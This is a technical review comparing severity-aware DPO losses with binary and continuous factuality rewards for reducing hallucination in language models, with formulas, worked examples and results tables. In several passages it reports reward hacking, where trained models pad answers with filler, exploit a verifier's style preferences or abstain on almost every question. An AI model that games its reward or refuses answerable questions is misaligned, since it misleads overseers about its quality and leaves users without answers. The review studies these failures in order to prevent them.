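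Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, needs no separate reward model. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · (r₊ − r₋))

with

r₊ = log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) and r₋ = log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x))

where

- x is the question, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one;
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer;
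- π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it;
- r₊ and r₋ are log-ratios, which show how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began;
- β controls how far the model drifts from the frozen copy;
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the gap r₊ − r₋ grows. The factor σ(−β(r₊ − r₋)) scales each pair's effect on the model and shrinks as the gap widens. With β at 0.1, the factor is 0.5 when the gap is 0 and 0.27 when the gap is 10.

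Suppose two pairs both prefer a correct biography of Marie Curie, but one rejected biography gives her birthplace as Kraków and the other describes her as a composer. When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, and both pairs have a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693 and a factor of 0.5. The factors may diverge later if the model learns one pair faster than the other, but the formula has no term for how severe each error is.

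### Weighting the rejected answer

HSA-DPO, from Xiao and colleagues, adds severity as a weight. A detector first grades the errors in each sentence of a response from 1 to 3, and a second model rewrites the response to remove them. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. The loss is

L = −log σ(β · (r₊ − S · r₋))

where S is the rejected response's mean severity over all its sentences.

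The weight changes how hard training pushes the rejected answer down, but not how hard it initially pushes the preferred answer up. The table shows both pushes at the start of training, before multiplying by β.

| Rejected response | Weight S | Push up on preferred answer | Push down on rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any response, ordinary DPO | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 sentences, 1 major error | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
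| 5 sentences, 1 major error | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 sentences, 2 major errors | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 sentences, all with major errors | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

HSA-DPO therefore penalises an answer with a weight below 1 less than ordinary DPO does. It gives a single major error an extra penalty only in a response of one or two sentences. In a longer response, it initially corrects the same error less strongly than DPO, although its stated purpose is to penalise severe errors more strongly.

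Later in training, HSA-DPO can push the rejected answer down harder than ordinary DPO does, because a smaller weight also makes the push fade more slowly. With a weight of 0.6, β at 0.1 and the preferred answer's log-ratio still at 0, this happens once the rejected answer's log-ratio falls below about −16. A developer could avoid the problem by dividing every severity by the dataset's average, so that a typical pair has a weight of 1.

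### Requiring a larger gap

The second method leaves both log-ratios alone and subtracts a margin from the gap between them. Alqahtani and colleagues use

L = −log σ(β · (r₊ − r₋ − λ · S/3))

where λ sets the size of the margin and S is the rejected answer's mean severity over its flagged errors. Dividing by 3 puts severity on a scale from 0 to 1. A worse rejected answer needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. Unlike DiVA's margin ranking loss, this loss never reaches zero, so a pair continues to push the model after its gap exceeds the margin.

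The published settings are β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. At the start of training, when the gap is 0, the factor is σ(0.1 × 0.5 × S/3):

| Mean severity S | Margin | Factor at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0, same as ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.5000 |
| 1, minor | 0.167 | 0.5042 |
| 2, moderate | 0.333 | 0.5083 |
| 3, major | 0.500 | 0.5125 |

Maximum severity therefore makes a pair's push only 2.5% stronger than under ordinary DPO, and less than 2% stronger than that of a pair with minor errors. The difference from ordinary DPO grows as the gap widens, but it cannot exceed about 5% at these settings. In HSA-DPO, by contrast, maximum severity triples the initial push on the rejected answer.

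A larger λ would give severity more influence. With β still at 0.1 and λ at 100, the starting factor for a major error would be σ(10), or almost 1. That is about twice the ordinary factor, which is the largest increase any margin can produce. The pair would also keep influencing training at nearly full strength until its gap approached 100.

### What severity added in the original experiments

The direct evidence on both losses comes from vision-language models. Xiao and colleagues trained two, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, and tested how often they described things that were not in an image. Object HalBench measures the share of responses that mention an absent object, and AMBER measures the share that contain a hallucination. AMBER also measures coverage, or how much of what the image shows a response describes. All figures are percentages.

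| Model and training | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER, responses | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untrained | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, HSA-DPO | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, untrained | 36.0 | 31.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, ordinary DPO | 14.3 | 19.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, HSA-DPO | 11.0 | 19.0 | 52.4 |

HSA-DPO had fewer hallucinations than ordinary DPO in all four comparisons, but ordinary DPO produced most of the improvement. For LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench, it accounted for 39.6 of the 41 points. (The paper's headline claims, reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, do not match its own table, in which LLaVA-1.5 improves by 89% and 63%.)

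The quality of the preference pairs mattered far more than the severity weight. When the second model rewrote responses without the detector's help, the trained LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an absent object in 42.1% of responses, compared with 5.3% for the full method. With coarse feedback from GPT-4V instead of sentence-level feedback, the figure was 17.0%.

It is also unclear whether the weight made the remaining errors milder, which was its purpose. GPT-4V rated the average severity of responses at 0.65 after ordinary DPO and 0.60 after HSA-DPO, a fall of 8%. The share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell by 14%. If HSA-DPO had mainly removed severe errors, average severity should have fallen by a larger percentage than the share of faulty responses. This is only a rough check, because the two measures may cover different responses.

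The ablation also lacks a run that gives every pair the same weight, equal to the average severity. This run would separate two effects of HSA-DPO, which changes both the average strength of the push on rejected answers and how that push varies with severity. If most weights were below 1, some of the gain could come from pushing rejected answers down more gently on average.

### The November 2026 comparison

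Alqahtani and colleagues compared both losses with ordinary DPO on the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. For ordinary DPO and HSA-DPO, they trained the model on the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues released.

To clean the data for the margin loss, two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, checked whether the preferred response in each pair was really better. A pair passed if either judge approved. LLaVA tried to repair the preferred response in each pair that failed, and a third model checked the repairs. This left 8,062 pairs in the "zero-shot" variant, where the judges received only instructions, and 7,874 in the "two-shot" variant, where they also received two worked examples.

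| Training | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, object mentions | AMBER, responses | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00 | 15.72 | 35.90 | 51.70 |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.67 | 11.98 | 25.20 | 49.90 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00 | 11.74 | 25.10 | 50.00 |
| Margin, zero-shot judges | 36.00 | 10.41 | 25.50 | 49.60 |
| Margin, two-shot judges | 40.33 | 12.81 | 26.90 | 50.40 |

The first column shows what the paper calls sentence-level object hallucination, and the second shows the share of mentioned objects absent from the image. Every training method reduced hallucination, but no severity-aware method was best in every comparison. The zero-shot margin variant did best on Object HalBench but slightly worse than ordinary DPO on AMBER.

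The comparison between HSA-DPO and ordinary DPO is the cleanest in the study because both used the same pairs. They scored almost the same, so the study did not reproduce the clear advantage HSA-DPO had in the original experiments. The absolute figures are much higher than the 5.3% that Xiao and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different training and evaluation settings. Alqahtani and colleagues warn against treating their local scores as equivalent to published ones.

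The margin variants differ from ordinary DPO in their loss, the pairs they keep, the repaired responses and the number of pairs, so their results cannot isolate the effect of severity. The zero-shot variant beat ordinary DPO by 1.67 points in the first column, but the two margin variants differ from each other by 4.33 points despite sharing a loss and settings. Changes to the data or chance variation between runs can therefore shift scores by more than the margin's apparent benefit. The margin is also unlikely to explain much of the 1.67-point gain, since it barely changes the training updates at these settings.

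Training with ordinary DPO on the cleaned pairs, and with the margin loss on the original pairs, would help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the cleaning. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance, which the study does not measure.

Coverage fell in every trained model, by 1.3 to 2.1 points, so some of the reduction in hallucination may come from the models describing less of the image. On POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the untrained model had the highest F1, at 84.18. The three trained models with valid results scored 83.87 to 83.91.

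None of these benchmarks measures severity, so they cannot show whether a method made the remaining errors milder. To test whether severity-aware training works as intended, researchers need to report errors at each severity level before and after training.

### Whether severe errors make the best training pairs

Severity-aware losses give the most weight to the worst errors. This is reasonable if those errors do the most harm, but the model may not learn the most from pairs that contain them, because when one answer is absurd, it may already prefer the other.

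*DA-DPO* (2026) tested a related idea on vision-language models. The researchers estimated the quality gap between the two answers in each pair, split the pairs into four equal groups by gap size, and trained a separate model on each group with ordinary DPO. Hallucination fell most in the model trained on the second-smallest gaps, and the benefit shrank as the gap grew. The model trained on the smallest gaps did less well, which the paper attributes to noisy pairs, including some in which the rejected answer was right. The estimated gap does not measure severity, since an invented detail can be both dangerous and hard to spot. But if severe errors usually produce large gaps, weighting by severity would emphasise pairs from which the model has less to learn.

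Other researchers weight pairs by how useful they expect each pair to be. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates clearly. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose answers are nearly identical, and applies the weight to the whole pair's loss instead of only to the rejected log-ratio. A developer could combine such a weight with a severity margin to adjust for usefulness and harm separately.

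### Text-only models

DiVA was designed partly for preference optimisation, but Huang and colleagues used its scores only to choose the best of 16 answers and left training to future work. The scores would suit a margin better than an HSA-DPO weight. If every score for a question shifted by the same amount, the weight would change, but the gap between two answers, which sets the margin, would not. A developer would still have to check those gaps against human grades first.

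As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a text-only study that trains with DiVA's scores or puts a graded severity score for factual errors into the DPO loss. Two studies come close. One grades the claims that determine the preference pairs, and the other uses a margin with binary labels.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays. They sampled eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts, and a verifier labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the patient's records. The score of a summary without repetition or boilerplate was

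U = A − 3B − 0.5C + 0.25 · min(n, 12)

where A, B and C are the numbers of claims with each label, in that order, and n is the total. If nine of ten claims have support and the tenth contradicts the records, the score is 9 − 3 + 2.5 = 8.5. If the records merely fail to address the tenth claim, it is 9 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 11. A binary scheme that counted both claims as unsupported would tie the two summaries.

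In each pair, the preferred summary had to score at least 2 points higher than the rejected one. Their claim counts could differ by at most six, so that a summary would not be preferred simply for being short. Liu and colleagues also limited the errors in the preferred summary and required a likely contradiction in the rejected one. They then applied ordinary DPO. Contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured with the verifier used to select the pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, the rate measured with GPT-4o fell much less, from 11.17% to 10.22%.

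The choice of pairs clearly mattered. In a matched test with three runs per method, GPT-4o judged 7.39% of claims contradicted after training on the selected pairs, compared with 10.16% after training on random pairs from the same summaries. But Liu and colleagues did not try equal penalties for contradicted and unaddressed claims, so it is unknown whether grading the penalties helped. The penalty is also the same for small and large contradictions.

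Their data also weakens the case that binary labels supply too few pairs. The eight summaries per prompt formed 60,480 pairs, and the researchers kept 1,513, or 2.5%. Only about 29% of their verifier's high-confidence contradiction flags were right, but pairs with a large overall difference were more reliable than any single verdict. The preferred summaries averaged 0.5 flagged contradictions and the rejected ones 4.8. When short answers contain only one claim each, the verifier's mistakes can't average out in this way.

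*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin in the DPO loss, but with binary labels. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer factual or hallucinated, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers wherever only the preferred one was hallucinated. They then set the margin to λ = 100 if only the rejected answer was hallucinated, and to 0 otherwise.

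The ablation isolates the effect of the margin better than the comparison on LLaVA does, because both methods in the ablation use the same swapped pairs. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Swapped pairs, no margin | Swapped pairs, margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.6% | 8.2% |
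| Llama-3-8B | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% | 6.8% |

A large margin helped four of the five models, often substantially. But GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, Qwen3-8B's rate of hallucinated answers rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after, although the model had improved the most on the researchers' own test set.

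Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that binary labels cannot represent partly correct answers. Their loss could use graded labels with little change. Instead of a margin of 100 for every hallucinated answer, it might use 33 for a minor error, 67 for a moderate one and 100 for a major one. Comparing these margins with a uniform margin of the same average, on identical pairs, would directly test the effect of grading by severity.

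Severity also appears in other kinds of training for text-only models. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) uses scores from 1 to 10 to train a hallucination detector, not the model that answers questions. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) includes the severity of rule violations in a reward for customer support agents, but it uses reinforcement learning instead of preference optimisation.

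## Whether binary or continuous rewards train more factual models

The best evidence against graded scores comes from reinforcement learning, where a flaw in the reward can shape thousands of updates. The model may learn to raise its reward without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared a binary reward with several continuous ones. The binary reward removed more false claims and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

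### The binary retrieval-augmented reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on prompts from real chatbot conversations. Before training, they collected three to ten web pages for each prompt. They then scored each response in three steps:

1. A keyword search picked the eight passages most relevant to the response.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, read the prompt, the whole response and the passages, and looked for contradictions.
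3. The response earned 1 if this verifier found no contradiction, and 0 otherwise.

The rule ignores claims that the passages don't mention, so it can penalise a mild error and miss a more severe one. A response loses the whole reward if it dates a treaty one year too early and a passage gives the right year, but it loses nothing for inventing a treaty that no passage contradicts.

A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training maximises the average of

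r(x, y) − β · D

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, D measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The main continuous alternative was VeriScore, a claim-by-claim pipeline similar to FActScore. Its reward is the share of a response's checkable claims that the evidence supports.

### From rewards to training signals

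Both rewards go through the same algorithm, which samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has four responses with ten claims each, containing 0, 1, 3 and 6 errors:

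| Errors | Binary reward | Advantage | Share of correct claims | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −1.53 |

The binary reward reduces the probability of the response with one error as much as that of the response with six. The continuous reward gives the two responses different scores, but it also makes the response with one error more likely, because that response scores above the group's average.

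If the four responses instead have 1, 2, 3 and 6 errors, every binary reward is 0. All four rewards equal the group mean, so the group provides no training signal. With continuous rewards, the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60, so the model still learns to favor responses with fewer errors.

Long answers make this problem more common. Chen, Asai and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-claim response is error-free 35% of the time, and only 3% of groups of eight have no error-free response. With thirty claims, the figures are 4% and 71%. The real reward is more lenient than this calculation because it ignores claims that the passages don't mention.

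*SEVA* (2026) describes the same loss of signal in training a verifier, and avoids it by giving partial credit for sound reasoning that ends in the wrong label. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) also uses partial credit instead of a pass-or-fail reward. The training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on heart-related questions from 36.2% to 50.2%, though the grading covered overall clinical quality, not just factual errors.

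### Results for Qwen3

The next table shows the main results for Qwen3-8B. Long-form hallucination is the share of false or unsupported claims in biographies and other descriptive answers. Short-form hallucination is the share of questions the model answers wrongly when it is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare the quality of open-ended answers, with a correction for length. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

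| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Continuous VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the two rewards were only about three percentage points apart, and nearly all of that difference came from biographies. On the other long-form benchmark, WildHallucination, the hallucination rate was 29.2% with the binary reward and 29.5% with VeriScore. The gap was wider for Qwen3-4B, at 37.7% versus 46.9% over both benchmarks.

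The difference in answer quality is more striking. Training with VeriScore lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while training with the binary reward lowered it by less than one. Chen, Asai and colleagues had already stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps, half as many as the other runs, to limit the damage to general ability. A longer run might have removed more hallucinations, but it would probably have lowered quality further.

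In biographies, the binary reward mostly made the model drop claims that were wrong or unsupported, rather than simply say less. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

### What the ablations isolate

VeriScore and the binary reward differ in more than their number of values. VeriScore judges claims one at a time and requires support for each, while the binary reward judges the whole response and requires only that nothing contradicts it. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three intermediate versions:

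- **Binary VeriScore** paid 1 if at least about half of the claims had support. It remained sensitive to writing style, and the model's general usefulness fell.
- **Conflict-only VeriScore** paid the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model learned to write correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
- **A 0 to 10 rating** came from the same verifier as the binary reward, which again read the whole response. The model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles.

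The first result shows that making a reward binary is not enough to prevent reward hacking. However, a cut-off of one half is far more lenient than requiring no errors, because a ten-claim response with four errors would still earn full reward.

The ablation with a 0 to 10 rating is the most relevant to severity scores because it keeps the same verifier and evidence and changes mainly the scale. Its failure suggests that extra levels make it easier for a model to exploit a verifier's biases. If a smoother style raises a rating from 6 to 7, training reinforces that style even though no fact has changed, whereas a binary reward would reinforce it only if it changed the verdict.

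But the prompt defines the rating as the verifier's confidence that the response contains no error, not as the severity of any error. It assigns 0 to 2 to "multiple clear contradictions", 3 to 4 to one clear contradiction, and 5 to ambiguous evidence. A wrong middle name and a fatally wrong dose could therefore both score 3. The experiment is evidence against a prompted confidence scale, and only indirectly against a score trained to grade severity.

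A model can also exploit the binary reward by saying very little. In an ablation with β at 0.001, the model wrote short, uninformative answers that were easy to keep free of errors, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the ablation probably used Qwen3-4B, and developers may have to tune the penalty for each model.

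### How much of the gain is abstention

The binary reward had its largest advantage on short questions, where it also gives full credit for "I don't know". After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned when to abstain but had gained hardly any knowledge.

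This behaviour depends on how the reward treats abstention, which is a separate choice from the number of levels. *TruthRL* (2025) argues for three levels because rewarding only correct answers treats abstentions and hallucinations the same. KnowRL rewards a correct answer more than an abstention. It is one of five methods that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* The last column of the table gives the probability of being right above which answering earns more reward, on average, than abstaining.

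| Reward | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| TruthRL, three levels | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, correctness term | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Under the binary reward, an answer never scores higher than an abstention, so only the drift penalty and the model's original behavior keep it from always abstaining.

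Training with KnowRL can make a model refuse almost every question. In four of the training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model refused 97% to 100% of questions. A fifth run, with a preliminary stage of supervised training and a lower learning rate, kept refusals near 0.2%. KnowRL's published model refused 93% of 500 test questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Amatya and colleagues still measured its accuracy as rising from 2.00% to 5.71%, because the metric excluded refusals.

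VeriScore has no obvious score for an answer that contains no claims, and Chen, Asai and colleagues do not say what score their version gave such answers. Some of the 15-point gap on short questions may therefore be due to the credit for abstention. Adding the same credit to a continuous reward would test this.

### The case for a continuous reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, also found that the share of supported claims is easy to exploit, but they repaired the continuous reward instead of replacing it. Their reward for a response in the right format is

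R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and W is 1 if a model judge prefers the response to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the rewards for detail and for relevance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions and averaged the results over six benchmarks. Win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

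| Reward | Supported claims, share | Supported claims, number | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The version that looked most factual had the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. In an early experiment, a model had little information about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes, so its answer began by admitting this and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

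Adding the relevance term lowered factual precision by less than two points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. This result weakens the argument that continuous rewards necessarily damage a model's other abilities. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as a share of claims and mention no relevance term, so they may have tested the version already known to be exploitable.

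The repair is incomplete because padding can still raise the reward. Suppose a response has ten claims, five of them supported. The first term of its reward is 5/11 = 0.45. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims would raise that term to 15/21 = 0.71, a gain of 0.26, while the relevance term can subtract at most 0.1.

Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the reward rises with the number of such filler claims. But their trained model included filler in 36% of biographies, no more often than the other methods that produced long answers, so it had not visibly learned to add filler to raise its reward.

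Their reproduction did not match the published gains either. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas in the published results it rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. This is weak evidence against the method, because they trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original run, and adjusted far fewer weights.

### Retraining both rewards

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct later comparison in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained five models with each reward as baselines for their own method. Their continuous reward included the detail and relevance terms. They measured the results with VeriScore's F1, which combines the share of claims that are supported with how close the number of supported claims comes to what is typical for the benchmark. The table shows averages across five long-form benchmarks.

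| Model | Original | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The results from the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points. The binary reward gave better results for three models and the continuous reward for two. Neither reward made much difference for the two smaller Qwen models.

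The share of supported claims was also similar under the two rewards, so the F1 scores do not seem to hide a trade-off between accuracy and detail. The share differed by about one point or less for four of the models. For Qwen3-8B, it was 2.4 points higher with the binary reward, almost entirely because of one benchmark, Factory. Both Llama models improved mainly by including more supported claims, not by making a smaller share of errors.

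These results conflict with the original ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on biographies from 76.2% to 45.8% with the binary reward. When Luo and colleagues trained the same model with that reward, the share of supported claims in biographies did not improve, going from 30.7% to 29.6%. The studies used different judges, and Luo and colleagues had less reason to tune the binary reward because it was only a baseline in their study. Still, they did not reproduce its large advantage.

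### A binary reward that damaged other skills

A stricter binary reward had the side effects that Chen, Asai and colleagues avoided. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, paid 1 only if a response had no unsupported or contradicted sentence. They compared this with a mixed reward:

R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

Here G is the same binary factuality score, C measures how much of a question-specific checklist the answer covers, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. The first two result columns are for factual benchmarks, and the last two are for tasks unlike the training data. All scores run from 0 to 1.

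| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Checklist tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek 8B, original | 0.206 | 0.364 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek 8B, binary | 0.512 | 0.163 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
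| DeepSeek 8B, mixed | 0.382 | 0.461 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

The binary reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers for Qwen3-4B and more than doubled it for the DeepSeek model. But the answers covered less of what the question required, and both models got worse at creative writing. The mixed reward improved both models on every measure, although it raised factuality less than the binary reward did.

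Penalising unsupported sentences may explain some of the damage, since a model can then lose its whole reward for a true statement that the verifier cannot confirm. Such mistakes are common. Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's labels by hand and found that it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. An all-or-nothing rule magnifies even rare mistakes. If a verifier had an independent 2% chance of rejecting each true claim, an entirely true response with thirty claims would pass only 55% of the time, while its share of supported claims would average 0.98.

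The mixed reward keeps the binary factuality score and adds partial credit for completeness, so an answer that covers the whole checklist but has one unsupported sentence earns at least 0.4 instead of 0. The experiment therefore does not show that continuous factuality scores are better.

### When extra levels help

Results from outside factuality suggest that the value of extra reward levels depends on how hard the score is to exploit. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models drew boxes around objects in images. The reward was the exact overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, so a model could raise it only by drawing a better box. Models trained on a binary version of this reward did as well as those trained on the exact overlap at the most lenient standard, but did worse at standards stricter than the cut-off used in their reward.

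*Physics-R1* (2026) recommends the opposite for physics problems. Its continuous reward had five components, and some rewarded formatting that a model could get right without solving the problem. If all the responses to a problem were wrong, these components still gave the best-formatted one the highest score. The binary reward gave no signal in that case, which was better than a misleading one.

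Factuality scores are closer to the physics case, because they rely on a fallible verifier and can be inflated by padding and style. The direct evidence that finer reward levels help is weak. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a binary reward raised Llama3-8B's precision by 0.7 points over supervised training, and a four-level reward raised it by 1.52. The four levels reflect whether the answer is right and whether the model seems to know the answer. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the four-level version, it gained only 0.33 points on a slightly different set of benchmarks.

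### Testing a severity reward

None of these rewards grades how bad each error is. Suppose a group has four responses with ten claims each. One response is entirely correct, and the others each contain one error: a near miss, a moderate error and a fabrication. The binary rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the shares of correct claims are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. After the algorithm rescales them, both sets give the same advantages, 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for the others, so VeriScore is effectively a binary reward for this group.

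A trained scorer such as DiVA could separate the three errors. One of its calibration problems would disappear, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, which cancels any shift that affects every answer to a question equally. Style might remain a problem, since a model under training could learn to exploit a scoring layer as it did the 0 to 10 rating. Scoring would also take a lot of compute, since a run of 2,000 steps with 16 prompts per step and eight responses to each prompt has 256,000 responses to score.

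The spacing of the levels would matter too. The next table gives the reward and the resulting advantage for two possible scales. The first converts severities of 0, 0.5, 2 and 4 directly into rewards, and the second keeps the reward for every false response well below the reward for the correct one.

| Response | Direct scale | Advantage | Scale with a gap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.04 | 1 | 1.66 |
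| Near miss | 0.875 | 0.72 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Moderate error | 0.5 | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Fabrication | 0 | −1.53 | 0 | −0.95 |

The direct scale trains the model to produce the near miss. The scale with a gap discourages all three errors in this group, especially the fabrication. It would also provide a signal when no response is correct, but it would then push the model towards the mildest error available.

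As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of such a reward with a binary one. A fair test would use the same evidence, prompts, drift penalty and number of training steps for both, give abstention the same credit, and count the remaining errors at each level of severity.
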